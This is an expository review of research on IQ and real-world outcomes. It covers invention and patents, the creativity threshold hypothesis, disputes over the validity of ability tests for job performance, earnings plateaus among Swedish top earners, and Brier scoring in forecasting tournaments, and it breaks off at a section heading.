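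Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017) quotes a paper by Aghion and colleagues that attributes 66% of the variation to IQ and 16% to parental education. These are shares of the variation the statistical model explained, not of all the differences between men who invent and men who don't. IQ also made more difference to sons of richer fathers. The researchers conclude that some very able men from poorer homes could have become inventors but didn't.

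### Practice improves spatial scores

A highly heritable skill can still improve with training. In 2013 Uttal and colleagues pooled 217 studies of spatial training and found that trained groups beat comparison groups by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, equivalent to about seven IQ points. Munoz-Rubke and colleagues describe experiments in which solving hard mechanical problems raised people's spatial scores, and the gain remained a week later.

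Zachary Hawes and colleagues pooled 29 experiments in 2022 and found that spatial training raised mathematics performance by about 0.28 standard deviations, less than it raised scores on the spatial tests themselves. Lubinski and Kell accept that training works but doubt that it can greatly change the path of someone whose strengths lie elsewhere. No experiment has tested whether training 13-year-olds leads to more patents 35 years later.

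Training also complicates the SMPY result. If tinkering with machines improves spatial scores, a high score at 13 partly depends on what a child has already been doing, and mechanical reasoning made up half of the score. Some of the extra 7.6% may therefore come from an early interest in machines.

### Most high scorers never patent anything

Predictions for individuals remain poor even at the very top. Lubinski and Benbow report on 320 people from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University, all of whom had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning by age 13. About three decades later, 44% of the SMPY group and 37% of the Duke group had doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population. Only 15% of the SMPY group and 9% of the Duke group had a patent, and only 7.5% and 4.3% had tenure at a research-intensive university.

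In *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) followed two less extreme SMPY cohorts for four decades and found that 4.1% had tenure at a major research university. The Duke group's rate was barely higher, though its members had had ten fewer years to earn tenure.

The Finnish records allow a similar check on men who were not selected through a gifted programme. Even if all 4,754 inventors had come from the top tenth of visuospatial scores, about 86% of the men in that tenth would never have become inventors.

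## Producing original ideas and the claim of a threshold at IQ 120

Psychologists study how people produce original ideas by asking them for unusual uses of everyday objects. People with higher IQs do somewhat better at this, with a correlation of about 0.25. The evidence is weak for the popular claim that IQ helps only up to about 120, and studies that looked for such a threshold disagree about where it is.

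### Unusual uses and missing words

In the alternate uses task, people get a few minutes to list unusual uses for a named object, such as a brick. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford developed it to measure what researchers now call divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied and unusual answers to an open question. Building a wall gets no credit because it is the normal use of a brick. Using the brick as a doorstop counts but is a common answer, while crushing it to make red paint is rarer.

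The simplest score is fluency, the number of valid answers. Originality is harder to score. Some researchers count answers that nobody else in the sample gave, but people who list more ideas have more chances of a unique one, and an answer that is unique among 50 people may be common among 5,000. Others use judges. In one of the datasets that Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) analysed in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, three people rated the originality of answers on a five-point scale. Using judges avoids the problem with sample size, but some studies ask them to rate novelty and others cleverness or overall creativity.

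In Sarnoff Mednick's remote associates test, from 1962, the person sees three words and has to find a fourth that goes with each of them. For "tennis", "meat" and "snow", the answer is "ball"; "court" goes only with "tennis". Mednick meant to measure how easily people reach distant associations, but each item has one right answer, and the solver must check every candidate against all three words, much as in a matrix item. According to *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving*, tests of this type correlate more highly with intelligence than the alternate uses task does. That is poor evidence that intelligence and creativity are closely related, since remote associates tests and intelligence tests have much the same format.

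### How closely ideas and IQ go together

In 1965 Michael Wallach and Nathan Kogan reported a correlation of 0.09 between intelligence and divergent thinking in 151 children. Many psychologists at the time thought the two were practically unrelated. Paul Silvia later reanalysed the same data with a model that removes random error and got 0.22. Kyung Hee Kim pooled the existing studies in 2005 and found an average correlation of 0.17.

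*The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) gives the most thorough estimate. It combines 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 people, and the average is 0.25 after correction for unreliable measurement. Before correction, the studies from Kim's period averaged 0.19, and later studies were no different. The rise from 0.17 to 0.25 therefore comes from the statistical methods, not from a change in what researchers observed. With a correlation of 0.25, the person with the higher IQ in a randomly chosen pair will also do better on the creativity test about 58% of the time.

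Gerwig and colleagues found signs that high correlations were missing from the literature, whereas publication bias usually inflates correlations. Correcting for this raised the average slightly, to 0.27. One explanation they offer is that researchers who believed creativity had little to do with IQ saw a low correlation as the desirable result.

Researchers tend to find higher correlations when they measure both abilities with a broad set of tasks and estimate what the tasks for each ability have in common. Weiss and colleagues list several between 0.40 and 0.51, and Gerwig and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study with a correlation of 0.63. Like the factor correlations in the word-pair study, these are higher than correlations between single tests would be.

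### What "be creative" changes

Some researchers tell people to list as many uses as they can, and others tell them to be creative. Gerwig and colleagues compared the correlations with intelligence for each combination of instruction and scoring:

| Instruction | Scored for number of ideas | Scored for originality |
|---|---|---|
| List many ideas | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Be creative | 0.17 | 0.34 |

The highest figure, 0.34, comes from 12 studies with 1,790 people. It is clearly above both figures in the left column, but its difference from the 0.26 beside "list many ideas" could be due to chance.

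Coming up with creative ideas takes more deliberate control than listing many ideas, because people must judge each idea and reject the obvious ones instead of writing down whatever occurs to them. In a related 2012 study, Roger Beaty and Paul Silvia reported that most people's ideas became more original as they went on, but people with high fluid intelligence began with fairly original ideas and improved less.

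Gerwig and colleagues found that creativity correlates 0.23 with fluid intelligence and 0.28 with crystallised intelligence, which reflects knowledge. If controlled reasoning were the whole explanation, the correlation with fluid intelligence should be the higher of the two. Knowledge, for example of bricks, paint and doors, may help as much as reasoning well.

The atmosphere of the session seems to matter even more than the wording. Wallach and Kogan presented their tasks as untimed games because they feared that exam nerves would create a false link with intelligence. Across ten studies with game-like instructions, the correlation with intelligence was 0.07, compared with 0.27 under test-like conditions. Games may remove anxiety, but they may also remove the reason to try hard, and a time limit may favour people who think or write quickly. The pooled studies can't separate these explanations.

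### Guilford's triangle

Guilford wrote in 1967 that a high IQ is almost necessary for high divergent thinking but does not guarantee it. On a graph with IQ along the bottom and originality up the side, people would fill a triangle, with only low originality at low IQs and everything from low to high originality at high IQs.

Other psychologists turned this into the threshold hypothesis, which says that IQ and creativity rise together up to a certain IQ, usually 120, and that above it the link weakens or disappears. A triangular graph doesn't imply a threshold, because in a filled triangle average originality keeps rising with IQ across the whole range. Weiss and colleagues recount that Guilford himself rejected the threshold. When he and Christensen drew the graphs for 25 tests that used word meanings, 20 looked triangular, but average scores rose gradually, without a break.

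Kim's 2005 review also compared samples with average IQs below and above 120. The correlations were 0.235 and 0.201, a difference small enough to be chance. Gerwig and colleagues did not repeat this comparison because a sample with an average IQ of 115 and one with an average of 125 contain many people with the same scores.

### How a straight line can look like a threshold

The traditional way to test the hypothesis is to split one sample at 120 and compute a correlation on each side. Suppose that IQ and originality correlate 0.30 in the whole population and that the relation is a perfectly straight line, so there is no threshold. The usual formula for range restriction also works in reverse. If U is the standard deviation of IQ in a group divided by 15, and r is the correlation in the whole population, the formula gives the correlation to expect within that group. Nine in ten people above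 120 have IQs between 120 and 135, so the upper group has a very narrow range. In a sample of 300 people, the split would look like this:

| | Below 120 | Above 120 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 273 | 27 |
| Standard deviation of IQ | 12.8 | 6.1 |
| Expected correlation with originality | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Correlation needed for statistical significance | 0.12 | 0.38 |

An extra 15 IQ points goes with an extra 0.30 standard deviations of originality both below and above 120. But the group above 120 is so small, and its IQ scores vary so little, that a researcher would most likely report a significant correlation only below 120, as the threshold hypothesis predicts. Weiss and colleagues add that most tests have few items hard enough to distinguish very high scorers, which lowers the correlation among them further.

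### Searching for the break

Emanuel Jauk and colleagues (2013) avoided choosing a cut-off in advance. They used segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at a break:

predicted score = a + b × IQ + c × (IQ − break)

The last term applies only to people above the break, so the slope is b below it and b + c above it. A program tries many positions for the break, picks the one where the slope changes most, and tests whether c differs from zero. Because the method compares slopes, a narrow range of IQs does not by itself produce a break.

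The 297 participants listed unusual uses for a can, a hairdryer and a knife, and answered questions such as "What can be elastic?" Four students rated the originality of the ideas. Participants also rated their own achievements in eight fields, from science to creative cooking, on a scale from never having tried the activity to having sold some of their work.

The threshold was at an IQ of 85 for the number of ideas, 100 for a lenient standard of originality (two original ideas) and 120 for a strict one (many original ideas). The study found no threshold for creative achievement. Benedek (2014), a co-author, takes this to mean that harder kinds of creativity need more intelligence, and that more intelligence helps creative achievement across the whole IQ range.

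Later studies placed the threshold at a different IQ or found none. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested Chinese children aged 11 to 13 in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*. Dechaume, Mercier and colleagues (2024) analysed scores from 854 children, 238 of them with IQs above 130, in *Is intelligence necessary and sufficient for creativity?*. Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) had by far the largest sample, drawn from an enrichment programme in Hong Kong, in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*.

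| Study | People | Measure | Break at an IQ of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jauk and colleagues | 297 | Number of ideas | 85 |
| | | Originality, lenient and strict | 100 and 120 |
| | | Creative achievement | None |
| Shi and colleagues | 568 | Number and variety of ideas | 109 |
| | | Originality | 117 |
| Weiss and colleagues | 456 and 438 | Mostly number of ideas | None |
| Dechaume and colleagues | 854 | Several creativity scores | None for total IQ |
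| Chiang and colleagues | 9,358 | Number of ideas | 102 |

Weiss and colleagues tested for a threshold in two samples. Segmented regression found no significant change in slope. The scatter around the line was even across the range, which also counts against Guilford's triangle, where scores fan out as IQ rises. They then modelled creativity separately at seven levels of IQ, giving most weight to people near each level, and found no systematic change in the spread of creativity. They call the search for a threshold "a wild goose chase". Only 47 people in one sample and 43 in the other scored above 120, so they could have missed a modest flattening at the top. However, two earlier studies that deliberately included many gifted students also found no threshold.

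The Hong Kong result is only weak evidence for a break at IQ 102. Below 102, students with ten more IQ points thought of about one more use for the object on average, and above it about 0.3 more. The overall average was 11.6 uses. The model with the break fit only slightly better than a straight line, scoring 33,634 against 33,636 on an index that penalises extra complexity, where lower is better. A model with the break fixed at 120 scored 33,643, worse than the straight line.

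The average IQ of these students was about 120, so if their scores followed a bell curve, only about a tenth were below 102. The break also moved with age, from about 110 in children under ten to about 95 in the oldest teenagers. Chiang and colleagues counted ideas without rating their originality, so the study provides little evidence about whether a high IQ helps people think of unusual ones.

### People who did not try

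Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, noticed that the graphs from Jauk's study included a few people with measured IQs of about 60. A random sample of the population would include some people who scored that low, but these participants had answered a newspaper appeal or an email to a university's mailing list. They suspected that a few participants had come for the money and made little effort, had been ill or had misunderstood the instructions, any of which would lower their scores on both tests.

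To see what this would do, the researchers simulated 400 people whose true IQs and true creativity were unrelated. They then multiplied each person's two scores by the same factor, which was between 0 and 1 and usually close to 1. A factor of 0.6 would turn a true IQ of 130 and a creativity score of 110 into 78 and 66.

After the simulation reduced scores for low effort, IQ and originality scores correlated 0.31 overall. Segmented regression found a significant break at an IQ of 120, with a correlation of 0.32 below it and −0.09 above it. The simulated people who made little effort scored low on both measures, which created a slope at the low end, while most of those who still scored high had made a full effort. When effort did not affect scores, false thresholds appeared less than 5% of the time.

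The simulation doesn't show that any real study went wrong in this way, but it fits some of the puzzling results. A student in a programme for able students who scores 95 on an IQ test may be having a bad day, and would then also list few uses for a pen. Questions about past achievements take much less effort on the day, which could be why Jauk and colleagues found no break for achievements.

### Whether a low IQ rules out creativity

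Guilford's original claim needs a different test because it is about the absence of people with low IQ and high creativity. Necessary condition analysis, which Jan Dul of Erasmus University Rotterdam developed, plots creativity against IQ and measures how much of the upper left corner, where these people would appear, is empty.

Suppose the IQs in a sample run from 80 to 130 and the creativity scores from 2 to 22, so the graph covers 50 × 20 = 1,000 units. Nobody with an IQ below 95 scores above 6, nobody below 110 scores above 10, and nobody below 120 scores above 16. The empty area above these limits is 15 × 16 + 15 × 12 + 10 × 6 = 480 units, or 0.48 of the graph. By Dul's conventions, an effect size from 0.3 to 0.5 is large.

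Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016), in *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, applied the method to eight studies with 12,255 people and consistently found the empty corner. *Third NCA study replicates the finding that intelligence is necessary for creativity*, from ERIM, the management research institute in Rotterdam, summarises a follow-up of people who took IQ tests in Warsaw at 11 or 13 and reported their creative achievements at 52. Correlations and segmented regression gave ambiguous results, but high achievement was rare among those with low childhood scores. The effect was larger in science, invention and writing than in music, dance or cooking.

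A corner can also be empty because so few people would be expected in it. If 5% of people have a low IQ and 1% have an outstanding creative record, and the two are unrelated, only 0.05% have both. Among the 1,594 people who took the test at age 11 in Warsaw, the expected number would be less than one.

Sorjonen, Wikström Alex and Melin (2017), in *Necessity as a Function of Skewness*, simulated 245,000 datasets of unrelated variables to see how large the empty corner gets by chance. For an outcome as lopsided as the Warsaw achievement scores, where most people have achieved little and a few a great deal, they would expect an effect of about 0.28 by chance. The observed effects were 0.21 in the larger Warsaw group and 0.30 in the smaller.

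An ordinary correlation also makes the combination of low IQ and high creativity less common, so its rarity alone doesn't show that creativity requires a minimum IQ. *Questionable necessity effects on creativity in the workplace* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) proposes generating many datasets with the same correlation as the real one and claiming necessity only if the real effect is larger than the effects in those datasets. For a study of 1,384 French workers, every reported effect was smaller than in the generated data. That study concerned personality and creativity at work, but the same check would be useful for IQ.

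Dechaume and colleagues also used this method and concluded that children needed a minimum total IQ or fluid reasoning score to do well at combining elements into one original product, and a minimum processing speed to do well at producing many ideas. The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than Guilford's, namely that very original people with low IQs are uncommon, as we would expect from any positive correlation.

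### Memory as a network

IQ scores leave most differences in originality unexplained, and the way people's memories are organised may account for some of these. Mednick proposed in 1962 that a word like "table" brings up one dominant association, "chair", and little else in less creative people. He thought this association was weaker in creative people, so they reached unusual ones more easily.

Researchers now study this idea by drawing memory as a network, with words as points and associations as links. Suppose one person's only route from "brick" to "drum" takes four steps, through "wall", "neighbour" and "noise". A person who also links "brick" directly to "noise" needs two steps, and is more likely to think of using two bricks as a percussion instrument.

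In 2014, Yoed Kenett and colleagues collected people's associations to a list of cue words and built one network for a more creative group and one for a less creative group. The less creative group's network was more spread out and broke into more separate clusters. In a 2018 study, they removed the weakest links step by step, and the more creative group's network held together longer. They interpret this as flexibility of thought.

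A network pooled from a whole group can't be compared with one person's IQ. In 2017, Mathias Benedek, Kenett and colleagues therefore built a network for each person from that person's judgements of how closely pairs of words were related. More creative people had shorter routes between words in their networks, but only with one of the methods the researchers tried for deciding which links to keep. Creativity also correlated with retrieval ability, which is how readily people can call up words on demand.

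In 2014, Beaty and colleagues tested both explanations in one model. Participants listed words in response to cues, and a computer measured how far in meaning each response was from its cue. People whose responses were further from the cues had more creative ideas on the divergent thinking tests. Fluid intelligence also predicted the quality of ideas in one of the two experiments, and retrieval ability did in the other. Distance and ability each predicted quality even when the model included the other. So memory and intelligence both seem to help predict creative ideas, though the evidence on the structure of memory depends more on how researchers analyse it.

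How people's existing associations are arranged also differs from how fast they form new ones, which the word-pair experiments measured. The correlations don't show whether a well-connected memory produces unusual ideas or years of looking for unusual ideas create the connections.

### Achievement and openness to experience

Outside the laboratory, intelligence test scores correlate weakly with creative achievement, which requires turning ideas into finished work. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, pooled 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an average of 0.16. The correlation was stronger for achievement in science than in the arts or everyday creativity. Their analysis left out studies of gifted students, as *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*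 points out, and therefore the long-term evidence on patents and publications.

*The Road to Creative Achievement* suggests that IQ matters for achievement partly because creative projects take planning and elaboration over a long time. It also cites a reanalysis of data that E. Paul Torrance, who designed a well-known set of creativity tests, collected from schoolchildren. Creative potential was the best predictor of their achievements up to 20 years later, and intelligence added to the prediction.

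Personality also contributes, above all openness to experience, which covers curiosity, imagination and an interest in art and ideas. Jauk and colleagues found that personality predicted creative potential better in people above the IQ threshold. In *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* (2019), the link between intelligence and creative achievement depended on how open people were.

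It is plausible that, among people with high IQs, only the curious ones use their intelligence on creative projects. But Weiss and colleagues warn that a threshold that depends on openness gives researchers one more thing to vary until a break appears. Confirming such a threshold would take a new sample and a break specified in advance.

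## Job performance and earnings

The most famous estimate of the correlation between IQ and job performance is 0.51, much higher than the 0.16 for creative achievement. More recent estimates are lower, at 0.31 and 0.22, mostly because of a dispute over one statistical correction. People with higher IQs also tend to earn more, although in Swedish data the link disappears among the best-paid men.

### How 0.28 became 0.51

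*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) compared 19 ways of choosing employees by how well each predicts job performance. By 2023 it had more than 6,500 citations. Its figure for general ability tests came from John Hunter's 1983 analysis of studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service used to match job seekers with work.

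Over several decades, the Employment Service ran more than 700 studies comparing GATB scores with job performance, which supervisors usually rated on a standard form. In most of the studies it tested people who already had the job, and in the rest it tested applicants but did not show employers the scores.

Sackett and colleagues retrace Hunter's steps for jobs of medium complexity, where the average observed correlation was 0.28. Hunter first corrected for the unreliability of the ratings, which he put at 0.60:

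0.28 / √0.60 = 0.36

He then corrected for range restriction. He had no scores for applicants, so he used the spread of scores among workers pooled from all the jobs. The workers in a single job had, on average, only 67% of that spread. Correcting for this raised the correlation from 0.36 to 0.51. Together, the two corrections increased the share of variance that the test predicts from 8% to 26%.

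### Why the second correction may not belong

Sackett and colleagues accept the correction for unreliable ratings but reject the one for range restriction. The employers never saw the GATB scores, so they must have hired people on some other basis, such as an interview, which narrows the spread of test scores much less than hiring on the test would:

remaining spread of test scores = √(1 − r² × (1 − u²))

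Here r is the correlation between the hiring method and the test, and u is the fraction of the applicants' spread on the hiring method that remains among those hired, which is 0.60 if the employer takes the top half of applicants. Sackett and colleagues found correlations of at most about 0.50 between ability tests and other hiring methods. If r is 0.50 and u is 0.60, the workers keep 92% of the applicants' spread in test scores. For the spread to fall to 67%, an employer would have to use a method that correlates 0.80 with the GATB and hire only the top 5% of applicants. It is hard to believe that nearly all the firms in the studies did that.

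Other reviews had a similar problem. Jesús Salgado and colleagues pooled European studies in 2003 and raised the observed correlation from 0.29 to 0.62. They estimated range restriction from 20 of their 120 studies and applied the estimate to all of them, although 78% of the studies had tested people who were already employed. They based some of their estimates on hiring rates, assuming that the test alone had decided who was hired. Sackett and colleagues checked that assumption against admissions at 174 American colleges, which offered places to 62% of applicants on average. If SAT scores alone had decided admission, applicants' scores would have been 54% more spread out than students' scores, but the actual difference was 20%.

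Without the correction for range restriction, Hunter's estimate falls from 0.51 to 0.36. Sackett and colleagues then included jobs of every complexity and a newer set of GATB studies. The observed correlations were 0.25 in the older set and 0.21 in the newer one, or 0.32 and 0.27 after correction for unreliable ratings. Averaging the corrected figures with those from the European review and a British one gave 0.31. About three quarters of the drop from 0.51 to 0.31 therefore comes from rejecting the range restriction correction, and the rest from using different studies.

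*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a less technical article by the same team, reports that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, have the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.42. Sackett and colleagues also stress that the correlation for ability tests varies widely and is below 0.13 in about a tenth of settings.

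The revision matters less in practice because employers rarely rely on one selection method. Sackett and colleagues found that, across all combinations of up to five common methods, the revision lowered the average correlation with job performance only from 0.51 to 0.47.

### Lower still in this century

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, pooled 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people. The average correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.16 as observed and 0.22 after correction. Of two applicants picked at random, the one with the higher test score will be the better performer about 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.51, 60% at 0.31 and 57% at 0.22.

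Sackett and colleagues suggested that the correlation between ability tests and job performance may have fallen because there are now fewer manufacturing jobs and more work depends on getting on with people. Critics reply that work has become more complex, which should have raised the correlation, since ability tests predict performance better in complex jobs.

Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity*, offer a possible explanation for both observations. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that applicants for any given occupation had become more alike in ability, which they attribute to rising education. An employer who considers only graduates has already screened out some of the people the test used to screen out. The highest estimate of the share of variance that ability tests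 predict was 42.3%, in the old corrected data, and the lowest was 2.6%, in the recent data. These are equivalent to correlations of about 0.65 and 0.16.

If Steel and Fariborzi are right, 0.22 may be a fair estimate of how well IQ scores predict performance among an employer's current applicants. It would be a much less useful estimate for a random sample of adults doing the same job, because many of them would never have applied for it.

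### The case for the higher figure

Ones and Viswesvaran (2023) give the strongest defence in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. They object that Sackett and colleagues estimated how much range restriction was possible instead of checking how much there was. The GATB manual reports the spread of scores in every sample, and Hunter used those figures. Workers in a job can become more alike for reasons other than hiring, such as employers dismissing some of the weakest and promoting some of the best, or top candidates turning down the offer.

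Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, repeated Hunter's method on the raw data from the newer GATB studies, which covered about 38,000 people. They reduced the pooled spread of scores by 10%, because applicants for one job vary less than the whole workforce, and estimated that the spread among applicants was only 6% larger than among workers. They also cite Salgado and Silvia Moscoso, who went back to hundreds of reports on the older studies and found that workers had 77% of the pooled spread, not 67%. After the 10% reduction, that becomes 86% of the estimated spread among applicants.

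Applying the usual formula to Hunter's 0.36 shows how much depends on this one number:

| Workers' spread as a share of applicants' | Where the figure comes from | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | Hunter's 1983 analysis | 0.50 |
| 77% | Salgado and Moscoso, older GATB studies | 0.45 |
| 86% | The same, with applicants' spread reduced by 10% | 0.41 |
| 94% | Newer GATB studies, with the same reduction | 0.38 |
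| 100% | No correction | 0.36 |

The simple formula gives 0.50 where Hunter reported 0.51. The later evidence is clearly against 67%, but it also suggests that making no correction is slightly too cautious. For jobs of medium complexity in the older studies, around 0.4 seems easiest to defend.

Ones and Viswesvaran think even 0.51 is too low. If employers hire people who seem bright, the spread of real ability narrows, but the random error in the test scores stays the same size. The spread of test scores therefore narrows less than the spread of ability, and the ordinary formula corrects too little. Ones and Viswesvaran prefer a 2006 formula that allows for this. The table shows the results for the GATB studies that measured job performance.

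| Type of job | Observed | Ordinary correction | Preferred correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Technical and skilled | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

Both sets of corrected values also allow for unreliable ratings. They rely on Hunter's estimate of the spread, so they would be lower if the newer estimates are right. The increase with complexity also appears in the observed correlations, so it doesn't depend on the corrections.

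The defenders disagree about why workers in the same job would be so similar in ability. Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that people drift into jobs that match their ability and that employers select for ability through education and interviews, even without a test. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, think it unlikely that people sort themselves this way, because they judge their own ability poorly. They also found that only 4% of the GATB studies covered jobs requiring a degree. They defend Hunter's method by arguing that the GATB served unemployed people choosing among all kinds of jobs, so the whole workforce was the right comparison.

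Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower figures but considers any corrected correlation a dubious basis for hiring decisions. Sackett and colleagues reply that employers want to know how well a test works among applicants, so a correction makes sense when there is good information about them.

The dispute was still going in September 2025, when six critics of the lower figure, including Kulikowski, Cucina, Ones and Viswesvaran, published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. Sackett and colleagues say they are not calling for an end to ability tests. Both sides agree that the correlation is positive.

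### What supervisors' ratings leave out

Almost all of these figures measure how well a test predicts a supervisor's rating of a worker. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate only about 0.52 on average. The correlation is about 0.60 for simple jobs and 0.48 for complex ones, where it is presumably harder to see who is doing well. Sackett and colleagues used 0.60 as their standard value when correcting for this disagreement. Using 0.52 would raise Hunter's 0.28 to 0.39 instead of 0.36.

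Dividing by the square root of the reliability corrects only for random disagreement between supervisors. Errors they share remain, such as overlooking how much a worker knows or favouring people they like. Cucina and Hayes argue that ratings miss much of the job knowledge through which ability improves performance, and note that supervisors often see little of the work they rate.

Hands-on tests, in which an examiner scores workers as they carry out typical tasks, avoid some of these problems. Cucina and Hayes reanalysed data that Hunter had collected outside the GATB programme. The correlation with ability was 0.49 for hands-on tests (11 studies, 3,281 people) and 0.27 for supervisors' ratings (12 studies, 3,605 people). Both figures are corrected for unreliability but not for range restriction.

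In the US Army's Project A, a large study of soldiers' performance, general ability correlated 0.63 with technical proficiency but 0.15 with ratings by supervisors and peers, both corrected for range restriction. However, the proficiency score included written tests of job knowledge, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on others. Results from hands-on tests are therefore better evidence that ability helps people do the work itself.

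Sackett and colleagues object that a hands-on test measures what people can do when they try their hardest, while a supervisor sees what they do on an ordinary day, when a mechanic who knows how to service an engine may still skip steps. Cucina and Hayes reply that soldiers' personality scores predicted technical proficiency (0.26) better than they predicted the ratings (0.18), which would be odd if the proficiency tests measured only maximum effort. They also think that mastery of the core tasks matters in its own right. Sackett and colleagues concede that their lower figures apply only to supervisors' ratings and that ability probably predicts training results and technical performance better.

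Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024) conclude in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable* that general cognitive ability predicts job performance about equally well at different levels of experience.

### The plateau among Swedish top earners

Pay is easier to measure than job performance. Most Swedish men in older generations took an ability test for military service. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) linked the stanine scores (on a nine-point scale) of about 59,000 of these men to their average earnings between ages 35 and 45.

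Overall, men with higher pay had clearly higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year the average score stopped rising and stayed about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. There was a similar but weaker plateau for occupational prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), ability did not account for the differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament.

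The plateau's flatness is more surprising than its level. If pay and ability both followed a bell curve and correlated 0.4, the top 1% of earners would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in ability. But men at the 90th percentile of pay would average about 0.5, so average ability would still rise steeply between those two points.

Keuschnigg and colleagues had predicted the flattening from theories that family background and cumulative advantage matter more than ability for reaching the top. Cumulative advantage means that early success, whatever its cause, makes later success more likely.

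Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 men enter well-paid careers that require ability, and that these men average one standard deviation above the mean in ability. Promotion then depends only on chance, such as a boss resigning at the right moment, and each promotion makes the next one easier. The 100 men who reach the top 1% are therefore a random draw from the 1,000, so they also average one standard deviation above the mean. If 20 of the 100 instead got there by inheriting a business and have average ability, the average in the top 1% falls to 0.8, slightly below that of the men beneath them.

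This shows that luck and background can produce a plateau and a dip, but not that they did in Sweden. Top jobs might instead reward drive, social skill or a willingness to take risks, none of which the test measures. The University of Amsterdam (2023) notes that the study covered only the cognitive skills of men in Sweden.

### No plateau in Finland

The most serious challenge comes from Finland. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), a preliminary draft, uses similar data on Finnish men born between 1962 and 1974, with earnings at the same ages as in the Swedish data. Below the top tenth of earners, the Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar, with average ability flat up to about the 40th percentile of pay and then rising.

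In Finland, men's test scores rose more steeply with pay in the top tenth of earners. Men at the 80th percentile of pay scored on average at about the 60th percentile on the test, men at the 90th at about the 68th, and men in the top 1% at the 80th. Of the men in the top 1%, 29% were in the highest stanine, the top of nine score bands. In Sweden, the share of men in the highest stanine was flat from the 90th to the 97th percentile of pay, then fell steeply.

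The coarseness of stanines doesn't seem to explain the Swedish plateau, because the Finnish curve had the same shape with stanines as with finer scores. Terviö suggests that the two countries may draw the line between wages and capital income differently, which would affect top earners most. Another possibility is that some future top earners in Sweden made little effort on the test. Swedes took it before military service and Finns in the first weeks of service, so the Finnish data leave out men who never served, but more than 85% of the top tenth of Finnish earners did serve. Terviö considers none of these explanations established.

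In the Finnish data, Statistics Finland replaces every wage in the top 1% with the median of that group, which removes the differences among those earners. But this can't have hidden a plateau that begins at the 90th percentile, and Terviö expects it to make the curve flatter at the top.

Even if the Swedish plateau is real, pay could still keep rising with ability. Keuschnigg and colleagues calculated the average ability of men at each level of pay, not the average pay of men at each level of ability. Among 10,000 men, only about 13 score more than three standard deviations above the mean. If four of them reached the top 1% of earners, men in this group would be about 30 times as likely as the average man to get there, but the four would raise the average ability of the top 100 earners by only about 0.1 standard deviations. When Terviö calculated average pay at each level of ability, it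 rose across the whole range and slightly faster near the top.

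## Forecasting world events in tournaments

Researchers can judge forecasts by comparing them with what happened, so they don't need supervisors' ratings. Among volunteers who spent two years forecasting political and economic events, those who did better on Raven's matrices were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of 0.23. The link was weaker at the end of the two years than at the start. A newer one-hour test predicts accuracy far better, though part of that test is making real forecasts.

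### Scoring a probability

Forecasters in these tournaments give probabilities instead of answering yes or no. Researchers usually score them with a formula that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

Brier score = sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability given − result)²

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a forecaster's probabilities and the result, which is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others. Suppose a forecaster gives a president a 75% chance of staying in office until the end of January and a 25% chance of leaving before then. If the president stays, the score is (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. If the president leaves, it is (0.75 − 0)² + (0.25 − 1)² = 1.125. Scores run from 0, for someone who was certain and right, to 2, for someone who was certain and wrong. Many writers count only one of the two squared errors on yes-or-no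 questions, which halves every score.

A forecaster can't improve this score by exaggerating or hedging. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the average score over many such events is

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

The first part depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The second part is zero when the forecaster says exactly p. For events that are 75% likely, a forecast of 75% scores 0.375 on average and a forecast of 60% scores 0.42. A forecast of 100% scores 0.5, which is no better than saying 50% every time.

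### The Good Judgment Project

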